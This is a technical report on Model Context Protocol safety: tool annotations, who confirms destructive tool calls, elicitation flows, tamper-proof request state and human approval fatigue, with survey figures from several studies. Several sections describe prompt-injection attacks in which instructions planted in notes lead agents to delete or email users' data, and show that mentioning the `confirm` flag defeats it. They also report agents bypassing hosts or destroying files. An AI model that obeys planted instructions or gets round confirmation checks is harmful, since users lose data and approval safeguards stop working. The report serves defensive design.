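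Prisma also sells the remedy, and its new version protects less than Madden claims. It has no reset command, but an agent can still add `-y` to an update and accept the loss of the columns and tables listed in the plan. To empty the whole database, the agent would first have to empty the schema file, a change Madden says reviewers would see. But if the agent edits the file and runs the update in the same session, there may be no review. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the production database's password from connecting directly and running any command.

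## What a tool's safety labels can do

To ask the user before a deletion, a host has to identify which tools delete things. Tool names are a poor guide, since `reset_workspace` could be harmless, and hosts don't normally inspect a server's code. In March 2025 the Model Context Protocol added four optional labels, called tool annotations, that server authors can use to supply this information.

### Four labels and their defaults

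| Label | Meaning when true | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may delete or overwrite something | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites, and not only a closed set of data | true |

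`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only for tools that change something. A tool with `destructiveHint: false` makes only additive changes, according to the Model Context Protocol's documentation for its C# development kit.

An unlabelled tool counts as destructive by default. Without `readOnlyHint`, a host should assume that the tool changes something, and without `destructiveHint`, that the change may destroy data. Caution is safer here because a host that wrongly treats a deletion as safe may lose the user's notes, while one that wrongly treats a search as dangerous only asks a needless question.

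On a host that follows the defaults, setting `destructiveHint: true` has no effect because true is already the default. Only values that differ from the defaults change the host's behaviour, and all of them make it less careful.

### Labelling the notes server

The author of the notes server would do best to keep `reset_workspace` away from agents altogether. If it stays, the three tools could carry these labels:

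| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` | What a careful host does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_notes` | true | not relevant | not relevant | true | Runs the search without asking, then treats the results as text a stranger may have written |
| `delete_note` | false | true | true | false | Shows the call and asks first; may retry if the connection drops |
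| `reset_workspace` | false | true | false | false | Shows the call and asks first; never retries without asking again |

Some of these values are debatable, such as whether a deletion is idempotent. The web framework Nuxt labels its sample delete tool idempotent, while *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a guide to OpenAI's command-line coding agent Codex CLI, labels deletion as not idempotent. Nuxt's label is correct if a note's identifier is never reused for another note. If the tool deleted notes by title instead, a retry could delete a new note with the same title.

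`openWorldHint` is harder still to set. True is the safer choice for `search_notes`, though many authors would choose false because a workspace is a closed set of data. Users paste web pages and emails into notes, and these can contain planted instructions. The label's main practical use is to warn a host about such text.

The labels don't show that a reset is worse than a single deletion, because both tools have `destructiveHint: true` and no label shows how much a call destroys. The host can only show the user the tool's description, "Resets the workspace," which the author still needs to rewrite.

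Suppose the author adds `email_note`, which emails a note to someone. Sending is an additive change, so `destructiveHint` would be false, although nobody can take the email back. A host that checked only that label would send it without asking. According to *When Neither Side Confirms*, Codex CLI lets a tool make changes without a prompt only if its labels say it is both non-destructive and closed-world, so `email_note` would still trigger a prompt.

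### Whether a host can trust a label

A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog recounts a dispute from the review of the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, thought the information would be useful if it were reliable, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". The argument behind the question has three premises:

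1. A label makes a difference only if a host acts on it.
2. A host may act on a label only if it trusts the server that sent it.
3. The operator of an untrusted server can send false labels, for example by marking a deletion tool read-only.

If all three hold, labels give no protection against a malicious server. In the same discussion, Basil Hosmer argued more strictly that hosts should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even `title`, an optional display name.

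As a compromise, the maintainers called every annotation a hint, required hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and let each host decide how much weight to give them. The C# documentation still reflects some of Hosmer's view, as it tells hosts never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers.

A host needs to trust a server only when it acts on labels that remove a check. It can safely act on a label that makes it more careful, because a false warning leads only to an extra question. A host that ignores the defaults and normally runs every tool without asking could therefore use `destructiveHint: true` from any server. On a host that follows the defaults, only labels that remove a check have any effect, so the host must trust the server to use them.

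If a host shows a tool's `title` in its approval prompt, a malicious author can give a deletion tool the title "Search notes" and the user may approve it. The blog post underrates Hosmer's point by treating `title` as harmless on the grounds that the worst outcome is a bad display name.

When a host trusts a server, such as a company's notes server, labels are still useful because they identify which of its tools delete things. But it is hard to decide which servers to trust. According to the blog post, most hosts trust any server the user has installed. Since anyone can list a server in the official registry, installation is weak evidence that a server's labels are true.

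Honest authors also mislabel tools. *When Neither Side Confirms* estimates that if hosts asked for approval before running any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, then in 5.4% of pairings between a host and a destructive tool, the tool would still run without approval because its labels wrongly mark it as safe.

### What hosts can use labels for

According to the blog post, the labels are most commonly used for confirmation prompts. A host may run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking, but warn the user before running a destructive one. Visual Studio Code, for example, skips its usual prompt for tools labelled read-only. Few other hosts use the labels this way. *When Neither Side Confirms* found that a destructive label changed nothing on 39 of the 41 open-source hosts it examined.

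Labels can also feed a policy engine, a program that applies an organisation's rules to each call. A company might forbid destructive tools outright, or block open-world tools in any session that has already read private data. Codex CLI has a simple version of this. According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, setting `destructive_enabled = false` for an app disables every tool that the app labels destructive. A deletion tool wrongly labelled read-only would not be blocked, so such a rule also needs other evidence, such as a list of tools the company has reviewed.

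Display is the least developed use. When the post appeared, no host let users filter tools by label or showed the labels in its approval prompts. The nearest equivalent in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

### What labels cannot do

A label does not restrict the server's code. If `search_notes` is labeled `readOnlyHint: true` but its code deletes notes, calling it will still delete them. The maintainers therefore advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox.

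Labels also don't help a model resist a planted instruction. The model can follow an instruction in a note it reads, whatever labels the tool definition contains. A host could use the labels to limit the damage, for example by requiring approval for every later call once a tool labeled as returning outside text has run.

Each label describes one tool, but much of the danger comes from combinations of tools. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, sees untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker who controls some of that content can tell the model to collect the private data and send it out. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

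The same thing could happen with the notes server and a separate email server. Someone plants an instruction in a note, and the model finds it with `search_notes` and emails the user's other notes to the attacker. Every label could be accurate, since `search_notes` is read-only and sending an email adds something. A host could notice the danger only by considering both servers together, and none of the four labels marks a tool as reading private data. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* points out that a tool correctly labelled read-only and closed-world could still read credentials from local files.

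A label is also the same for every call, so `execute_sql` has to carry `destructiveHint: true` even when it only counts rows.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, add that the labels don't show a host how to undo an action or check whether an interrupted one took effect. A deletion that the user can reverse for 48 hours therefore has the same labels as a permanent one. `idempotentHint` indicates that a host may retry a call, but it doesn't provide an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise and ignore a repeated request.

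### How often servers label their tools

For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) listed 24,135 servers in the official registry in August 2026 and kept the 7,258 active ones that run locally and install from npm, the main package collection for JavaScript. Afsar drew 400 of these at random, started each one once without credentials or repairs, and requested its tool list. By contrast, many studies of MCP servers pick popular ones or repair broken ones until they run.

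Of the 400 servers tested, 195 (48.8%) responded properly, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials and 2 had no available package. The 195 offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no labels. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers tested in the same way, 41.5% of tools had no labels, so studies of popular servers probably overstate how common labelling is.

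Afsar's sample covers less than a third of the registry and leaves out servers that won't start without a credential. The omitted servers may include many that can do serious damage, since a tool that deletes records in a company's database normally needs a password. Afsar also counted labels without checking whether they were correct.

Trofimov and Novikov studied remote servers instead. They requested tool lists from all 9,234 remote addresses in a registry snapshot from 27 July 2026, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. Of the 98,291 tools they collected, 74.0% had at least one label. A single publisher accounted for 45.0% of the tools and set all four labels on every one. Without that publisher's tools, the labeled share was 52.8%. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%). The three samples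 differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

In Trofimov and Novikov's census, only 3.1% of tools had labels declaring a destructive operation, and leaving out the dominant publisher barely changes this figure. Another 26.0% had no labels. The defaults treat unlabeled tools as potentially destructive, so a host that followed them would put at least 29% of the tools in that category. Users would see many needless prompts, which gives host developers a reason to ignore the defaults.

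Server authors have little reason to add labels that few hosts use. They also had a poor model to copy, since one of the project's own example servers labeled only one of its 18 tools until early 2026, when the contributor olaservo (2026) wrote a change that labels them all.

According to the blog post, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as a nuisance and prefer sandboxes, while companies want additional labels.

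### Proposals for further labels

Anyone can propose a change to the protocol through a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). In March 2026 the blog post listed five that would add labels or something similar. Two were drafts, meaning they had a sponsor and were under informal review (Model Context Protocol, *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*). The other three, `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`, were at the proposal stage.

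SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", is the draft most relevant to credentials and destructive actions. Staff at GitHub and OpenAI wrote it after running into gaps in production, and *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, by kapil8811, describes an experimental implementation. The proposed labels would cover how sensitive the data is (including credentials and financial records), where a tool's inputs and outputs go, and how severe the outcome of a call could be, which might distinguish `reset_workspace` from `delete_note`.

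The Tool Annotations Interest Group coordinates this work. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI as its leaders. The group can only recommend changes. Its agenda includes SEP-1913, SEP-1984, which proposes a broader set of labels, and SEP-1862, which proposes checks before a call. Such a check could presumably let a host tell whether an `execute_sql` call would count rows or drop a table. The group is also considering whether a tool's labels should be able to change from call to call and whether tool results should have their own labels.

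None of this has become part of the protocol. The July 2026 revision left the four labels unchanged. The Model Context Protocol list of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from 5 October 2026, includes none of the proposals on the group's agenda.

New labels would also raise Spahr-Summers's question. If an author left the sensitivity label off a tool that reads passwords, a host would have to either treat the tool as harmless or treat every unlabelled tool as if it read passwords.

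## Who confirms a destructive call

Even when a tool is labeled as destructive, the host or the server still has to ask the user to confirm the call. The host can ask before it forwards the call, and the server can ask after receiving it. In most of the combinations of open-source hosts and destructive tools that researchers have examined, neither asks.

Confirmation is a decision that comes from outside the model and can block the call. A log entry doesn't count because it can't block anything. The most common safeguard that server authors build, a question that the model answers, doesn't count either because the decision comes from the model.

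### Why `confirm=true` is not confirmation

The notes server's developer might try to protect `reset_workspace` by adding a `confirm` argument and refusing any call without `confirm=true`. But the model writes this argument along with the others, so if it has misread the task, it will set the flag for the same reason it chose the tool. *Asking the User for Input*, a lesson for server developers from the software consultancy Bitovi, calls such an argument "a confirmation the model can grant itself".

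*When Neither Side Confirms*, published in November 2026 by Junwei Yao and four co-authors, tested a confirmation flag on a small server whose `delete_note` tool required it. When the user had asked for a deletion, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user. The deletions were legitimate, but in those runs setting the flag did not involve a separate decision to confirm them.

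Two variants have the same weakness, since neither requires anyone but the model to approve the call. Some tools only simulate a deletion until the model sets `dry_run` to false. Others return a preview and a code, and act when the model sends the code back. A preview may help the model notice that it has picked the wrong workspace.

Other cases are less clear. A user who clicks "always allow" has made a decision, but that decision can't block any later call. The coding agent Qwen Code has a second model judge each call. This fits the definition because the judgement comes from outside the model that wrote the call, but the second model can also make mistakes. The research below counts only decisions by people.

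### Asking before a reset

If `reset_workspace` has to stay available to agents, the server can request the user's confirmation through elicitation. Before July 2026, a server could hold a call open while it waited for the answer, which tied the exchange to one running copy of the server. Under the current rules, the server ends the call by returning a question, and the host calls again with the answer.

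Suppose the author also adds the `workspace` argument that the tool lacked. A reset then goes as follows:

1. The model chooses `reset_workspace`, and the host sends the call. The request states that the host can show forms.
2. The server counts the notes, deletes nothing and returns a question.
3. The host shows the question, and the user accepts, declines or closes it.
4. The host sends the call again under a new request number, with the user's answer.
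5. The server checks the answer and deletes the notes, or reports that it has changed nothing.

The server's reply in step 2 looks like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_reset": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Permanently delete all 212 notes in 'Personal'?",
        "requestedSchema": {
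          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "confirmed": { "type": "boolean", "title": "Yes, delete every note" }
          },
          "required": ["confirmed"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "PROTECTED-TEXT"
}
```

The second call carries these parameters:

```json
{
  "name": "reset_workspace",
  "arguments": { "workspace": "Personal" },
  "inputResponses": {
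    "confirm_reset": {
      "action": "accept",
      "content": { "confirmed": true }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "PROTECTED-TEXT"
}
```

The model writes only the contents of `arguments`. The host fills in `inputResponses` from the form, so the answer comes from outside the model. The server deletes nothing without that answer.

The server has to check both `action` and `confirmed`. A user who submits the form without ticking the box sends `accept` with `confirmed` set to `false`, and a server that checked only `action` would erase the notes. Bitovi recommends that the tool stop, rather than ask again, after a refusal, a closed dialog or an unticked box.

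This protection works only if the agent can reach the server solely through the host. An agent with a command line and a token for the server could send both requests itself, much as the PocketOS agent called Railway's API directly.

### Protecting the state that passes through the host

The server keeps no record between the two calls. It puts any data it needs for the second call into `requestState`, a piece of text that the host must return unchanged. The notes server could store the number of notes there and refuse the reset if the user has written more since the question appeared.

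A compromised host might change the text before returning it. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, gives an example with a tool that deletes files. The state records that the server is at step 1, asking the user about files `a`, `b` and `c`. The host returns a state with step 2 and the path of a system file instead. The server then skips the question and deletes the system file, which the user was never asked about.

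Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat the state a client returns as if an attacker had written it. If the state affects permissions, access to data or what the tool does, the server must protect it against changes and reject any state that fails the check. One method is an HMAC, a short code that the server computes from the state and a secret key. Anyone who alters the state would need the key to produce a matching code.

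Text that looks scrambled may still be easy to read and edit. The Model Context Protocol's May 2026 announcement of the new flow included a sample state in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The sample decodes to a step number and a list of three files, and anyone could edit and re-encode it. The final specification instead uses a placeholder for text encrypted with a method that also detects changes.

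A genuine state can also do harm if someone sends it twice. The specification recommends that the protected text include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request, so that a server can reject it from another user or with different arguments. These measures shorten the period in which a replay works but don't prevent one. If a host repeats an approved reset after a lost connection, the second reset could erase notes the user has just written. A server that needs each approval to work only once must keep its own record of the approvals it has used.

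Protecting the state stops a dishonest host from switching the target or using another user's approval, but it doesn't prove that a person answered, because the host can write `"confirmed": true` itself. Docker's *MCP access policies* warns that even an honest autonomous host may answer confirmation requests programmatically, and advises administrators to forbid outright any operation that must never run.

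### When the host cannot ask

The host indicates on every request whether it supports elicitation, and a server must not send a question to a host that doesn't. Without elicitation, a server can either fail open, performing the action without confirmation, or fail closed, refusing to perform it. Vendors have made different choices.

Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* describes a database server that fails open, running the tool if the host can't ask for confirmation. The server asks only about tools that the operator has listed, and the list is empty by default. If the operator lists `delete_document_by_id`, the server asks before running it, but the model can still delete the same documents through the general query tool without confirmation.

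Okta, which sells login and identity management, added elicitation to its open-source server in March 2026 for actions such as deleting applications and deactivating users. Okta (2026) described the change as human oversight of destructive actions. But when a host does not support elicitation, the server returns data "for the LLM to handle confirmation", which leaves the decision to the model.

The choice can also vary by tool. Harness' *Approvals and safety* says that the company's release management server blocks deletions when it can't ask for confirmation, but still lets the model create, update and execute things. This protects against the most obvious loss, though executing the wrong release may do as much damage. According to Harness, Claude Desktop and Windsurf can't yet show confirmation requests, so this behavior affects widely used hosts. Operators can also set a risk level below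 which the server never asks for confirmation, and a session can make that level stricter but not looser.

Docker's gateway sits between agents and tool servers. When an administrator has required approval for a call, the gateway denies it if the host can't prompt the user or the user declines. Each answer applies to a single request, so the gateway asks again for every matching request. The prompt shows the tool's name and the administrator's reason for requiring approval but not the arguments, so a user asked to approve `delete_note` would not learn which note would be deleted.

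| Server | If the host cannot ask |
|---|---|
| Couchbase | The tool runs |
| Okta's open-source server | The model handles the confirmation |
| Harness | Deletions stop; creating, updating and executing go ahead |
| Docker's gateway | The gateway denies the call |

Körbächer advises a clean refusal whenever a destructive operation needs an answer that the host can't supply.

### How many servers ask

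*When Neither Side Confirms* measured how common confirmation is in a sample of the 17,554 suitable Python, TypeScript and JavaScript repositories in the official registry. The sample consisted of the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 others chosen at random, and the study examined their code without running it. A program picked out tools that looked destructive, for instance because their names contained "delete" or "send". Two language models from different companies classified 366 of these, and a third settled disagreements. The models judged 269 tools destructive and placed each in one of five tiers.

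| Tier | What the server does before acting | Estimated share of destructive tools (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and it sends no destructive label | 70% (43–88) |
| T1 | Sends a destructive label but never asks | 20% (6.1–44) |
| T2 | Requires something the model can supply, such as `confirm=true` | 8.9% (4.4–16) |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can, and otherwise proceeds | 0.2% |
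| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

In T0 and T1 the server does not request confirmation, so an estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% interval 82% to 95%) have no server-side confirmation.

This estimate depends on a large correction. The team listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and found that its program had missed 83% of the destructive ones, often because developers had registered them in unusual ways. None of the missed tools prompted a person to confirm. The program looked for confirmation steps, so it found tools with them more easily, and the flagged tools alone made confirmation look more common than it is. The split between T0 and T1 is uncertain, as the wide intervals show, but their sum stays between 87% and 91% when any one of the 17 audited repositories with missed tools is left out.

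Two people checked 60 of the models' classifications and agreed with the models on the tier for 58. They disagreed with the models more often on whether a tool was destructive. Each time, the models had called an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The team also edited the code of 20 real tools to match a known tier, left four unedited and wrote 30 artificial servers. Both models classified all of them correctly.

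Elicitation is rare enough that the team could read every case. Of the 1,000 repositories, 36 mentioned it, and 19 used it by default before a destructive action, covering 168 tools. If the host couldn't relay the question to the user, 100 of those tools fell back on a flag that the model could set, 30 proceeded without an answer, and 38, fewer than a quarter, refused.

### What hosts do by default

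The same team examined 41 open-source hosts, mostly the projects with the most stars in each category. Of these, 25 were applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 were kits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced how each host's code would handle an ordinary MCP call after a fresh installation. A second agent from another company independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

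Thirty-two of the 41 hosts had no approval step by default: all 16 development kits and 16 of the 25 applications, including Cline, Goose, LibreChat, Open WebUI and n8n. Seven asked before ordinary calls: Visual Studio Code, Gemini CLI, Zed, Crush, Continue, Kimi Code CLI and Jan. Codex CLI decided based on the tool's labels, and Qwen Code used its second model.

The result for the development kits arises partly because 12 of the 16 leave confirmation to the developer, offering an approval option or a point where developers can add their own check. Developers who wrongly assume that the kit requires confirmation by default will release applications that run destructive calls without it.

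Some hosts ask the user to confirm particular dangerous actions but not ordinary deletions. LobeHub, for example, asks for confirmation of blacklisted shell commands and paths to credential files, but runs a `delete_note` call on a user-added server without asking.

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, collected 1,723 GitHub applications with at least ten stars. They developed categories by hand from 50 of them, then had a language model read up to 20 relevant files from each of the others for signs of human oversight. In 638 of the 1,714 applications that could be classified (37.2%), the code stopped a tool call until the user approved it.

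Other controls were more common than approval steps. Just over 77% of the applications let the user switch servers or tools on and off beforehand, and 90.8% kept logs. The most common combination, found in 40.0% of applications, was a log and a list of enabled tools with no approval step. In such an application, a user who enables the notes server for searching also enables `reset_workspace`, unless the list works tool by tool and the user switches that tool off. One in five applications had neither an approval step nor a list.

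The 37.2% is close to the 8 of 25 applications (32%) in Yao's sample that ask or decide from labels by default, but the two figures measure different things. Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code, including one that users may have to turn on, while *When Neither Side Confirms* traced calls after a fresh installation. For example, Majeed and colleagues describe the desktop program 5ire as asking before each tool call, with options to allow the tool once, always or never, while Yao's team lists it as having no approval step by default. The program may have changed between the two studies, or the prompt may not appear until the user changes a setting.

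The larger study also counts programs that most people would not call hosts. About a fifth were tools for testing or building AI systems, and nearly a tenth were infrastructure that manages other servers. In a check of 30 applications, the model's labels were right 96.5% of the time, so the broad definition of a host is a bigger concern than misclassification.

### Test runs with a planted instruction

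Reading code shows which path a call takes, but not whether a model would make the call. Yao's team therefore connected its test server to seven hosts and asked each to delete a note. The coding agent opencode and four development kits deleted it without asking anyone. Codex CLI and Crush showed an approval dialog, and cancelling it prevented the call. With no user present, Codex CLI refused. The results matched the team's reading of the code except for opencode, because the release under test did not support elicitation, although the code the team had read did.

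The team then tried prompt injection through the four development kits. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one of them, and the list contained a planted instruction to delete a second note. The team wrote this instruction in four styles and ran each style five times per kit on each of five low-cost models. It ran these tests on three setups: a server with only a destructive label, a server that required a `confirm` flag, and the same server with an instruction that told the model about the flag.

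Each cell shows how many of the attempted deletions succeeded.

| Model | Label only | Flag, instruction omits it | Flag, instruction mentions it | Deletions in 240 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 of 80 | 58 of 80 | 77 of 80 | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49 of 49 | 51 of 52 | 53 of 53 | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 43 of 43 | 17 of 35 | 41 of 41 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 10 |
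| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | none attempted | none attempted | none attempted | 0 |

Four models deleted the second note in 479 of their 960 runs, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never tried to. On the server with only a label, all 180 attempts succeeded because nothing could block them. The flag stopped 42 of 169 attempts when the planted instruction didn't mention it and 3 of 175 when it did. The flag is therefore a small obstacle, and an attacker who has read the tool's schema can get around it by mentioning it in the planted instruction.

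The choice of model affected the number of deletions far more than the choice of kit, with between 105 and 126 deletions on each kit. Larger models may resist these instructions better, but the team tested none. A user whose host has no approval step depends entirely on the model resisting such instructions, and DeepSeek's clean record covers only four styles of attack.

Approval steps also affect how often attacks on coding agents succeed. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), a test of these agents' security settings, turned on automatic approval in six of them, and attacks succeeded more often on all six.

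### Combining servers and hosts

Either the server or the host can prevent an unapproved deletion by asking the user first, so measuring the risk requires figures for both. Yao's team paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out what would happen by default, weighting the tools to represent the registry. One server in the sample has a tool for dropping a database that asks the user to confirm through elicitation, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question. Cline and LibreChat neither relay such questions nor ask their own, so with either host the tool drops the database without confirmation.

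| What happens by default | Pairs with the 25 applications | Pairs with all 41 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The host asks the user | 31.9% | 19.5% |
| The server asks through elicitation | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| The server asks another way, such as on a web page | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| The server refuses | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| A second model decides | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| The call runs with no approval | 60.7% | 74.9% |

Whether anyone confirms a destructive call depends mostly on the host's default. Servers add so few confirmation checks of their own that the share of destructive calls run without approval is close to the share of hosts without an approval step.

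These are shares of pairs, with every host counted equally, so they don't show how many people are exposed. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the first figure from 60.7% to 47.5%, so those seven almost never let a destructive call through without asking the user. The team couldn't check their code and classified them from their documentation. If that documentation is accurate, users of some of the best-known hosts are better protected than the 60.7% suggests. Someone who builds an agent with one of the development kits is less protected.

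The figures also describe default settings. An operator can turn confirmation on, and a user can turn it off by clicking "always allow". The figures cover only the tools that the team's program flagged, and adding the ones it missed raises the share for all hosts from 74.9% to 77.3%.

### What would close the gap

The team recalculated the table under three changes. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the user would have to answer a question about a tool that the program flagged but the models judged not to be destructive.

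| Change | Destructive calls that run unapproved, applications | Destructive calls the server refuses because the host can't relay its question | Questions about non-destructive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool insists on an answer | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

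Universal support for elicitation would help little, because most servers never use it. Changing hosts to follow the protocol's own defaults would help most. The remaining 5.4% involve falsely labelled tools, and counting the tools that the program missed raises the share to at least 10.6% across all hosts.

A host following this rule would ask users to confirm most calls that don't need confirmation. The 82.6% figure understates the problem because it covers only tools that the program flagged as looking destructive. The host would also ask about every unlabelled search, and most of the tools in Afsar's sample had no labels. Users who face that many prompts may stop reading them.

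Requiring confirmation at every server would eliminate unapproved deletions, but only by making most of the tools unusable. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the server would refuse the call even though the host had already asked the user and the user had said yes.

### "The server need not ask, because hosts do"

Some server authors leave confirmation out on purpose. Their argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

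1. The host asks the user before each destructive call.
2. The host's question tells the user enough to decide.
3. A second question from the server would only be a nuisance.
4. Therefore the server need not ask.

The server for QGIS, an open-source program for making maps, follows this reasoning. Its tools can delete map features and run arbitrary code. In March 2026, the server's developers fixed a version that let calls through without confirmation on hosts without elicitation, according to the release notes (QGIS, 2026). Later, in version 0.11.0, they switched the server's own confirmation off by default because users were getting two prompts for one action. The notes for version 0.12.0 give the setting that restores it (QGIS, 2026). According to *When Neither Side Confirms*, the project's instructions for developers explain the default by stating that "MCP clients gate destructive tool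 calls themselves".

The first premise, that the host asks for confirmation, doesn't hold in general, because 32 of the 41 open-source hosts don't ask by default. The users who complained about double prompts evidently had hosts that asked. Someone who connects the QGIS server to Goose or Cline gets no prompt from either the host or the server, and would see no sign of this in the server's behaviour before the first deletion.

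Even when a host asks the user to confirm a destructive call, the user may not know what they are approving. The host can show only the tool's name, description and arguments, and a user can learn little from these about what `reset_workspace` will do. The server can look up the workspace and report that the call will delete 212 notes.

The third premise is true only when the first two are. When the host's question is vague, a second, more specific question may be worth the annoyance.

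One tool server manages Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, where a mistaken deletion can take a company's service offline. The server supports rules for when to ask the user, but by default it proceeds if the host can't relay the question. This is harmless only if such hosts ask the user themselves. Of the 41 hosts that Yao's team examined, 33 don't relay servers' questions (a feature called elicitation) by default. Six of the 33 ask the user before ordinary calls, one relies on a second model, and 26 do neither. The default is therefore wrong for most of the hosts it applies to. Refusing the call instead would be safer on the 26 but would needlessly block users of the six.

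A server author can get around this dilemma by having the tool return a preview and leaving the deletion to a person working in another program. The tool can also send the user to an approval page on the author's website, which works with any host but requires the author to run a login system.

### What the specification leaves undecided

The Model Context Protocol only recommends that hosts ask the user, so a host that never asks still complies. Servers must handle a user who declines or closes the question, and a host that fails to process it. But the protocol doesn't say whether a destructive call should then proceed, or what a server should do when the host doesn't support elicitation. Couchbase's server and Docker's gateway do opposite things, and the specification permits both.

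A host also can't signal to the server that it has already asked the user to confirm a call. *When Neither Side Confirms* proposes adding such a declaration, so that a server could skip its own prompt when the host had asked and refuse the call when no one had. This would prevent the double prompts on the QGIS server and the needless refusals on the Kubernetes server. It would depend on hosts making the declaration truthfully, and the declaration would need a precise definition. A host whose user clicked "always allow" last month could accurately declare that it obtains approval, although nobody had seen the call in question.

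## Safeguards that work without a person's answer

A host that asks for approval before every destructive call depends on the person who answers. People misjudge prompts or stop reading them, and an agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask. Other safeguards limit what a call can destroy, whether or not anyone approved it.

### How people answer prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding work, without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one prompt in each session with a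 clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing prompts with an automated check. The trend within sessions is harder to dismiss. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although the stakes were the same throughout. (Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.)

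Better approval prompts help people refuse unsafe requests, but people still approve some of them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when shown a short description of the action, 32.5% when shown the user's original instructions and a full log of events, and 24.2% when shown a statement of the action's combined consequence. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

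In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. At one point it proposed permanently deleting an old work timesheet, though nobody had asked it to. Between 35% and 59% of the people who saw the prompt approved the deletion, depending on how the permission system worked.

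Many users see no prompts at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic.

### Reported harm to files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting and other writes made up 44% of the operations, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% described a permanent loss, either total (23%) or partial (17%). People are more likely to post about a loss they can't repair, so the share of permanent losses among all mishaps is probably lower.

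Gaps in human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. For instance, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever code that file contains.

### A filesystem that can undo an agent's work

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the real disk. (A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files.) It works in three ways:

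- Staging keeps the agent's writes and deletions in a separate area. The agent sees the changed files, but the originals stay as they were until the user commits the changes, which the agent can't do.
- Snapshots record the state after each command. The agent gets a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state.
- Access rules apply to file paths, whichever command touches them. If no rule settles an access, YoloFS asks the user and refuses if no answer arrives in time. Reading a password needs a rule of this kind because nobody can undo it.

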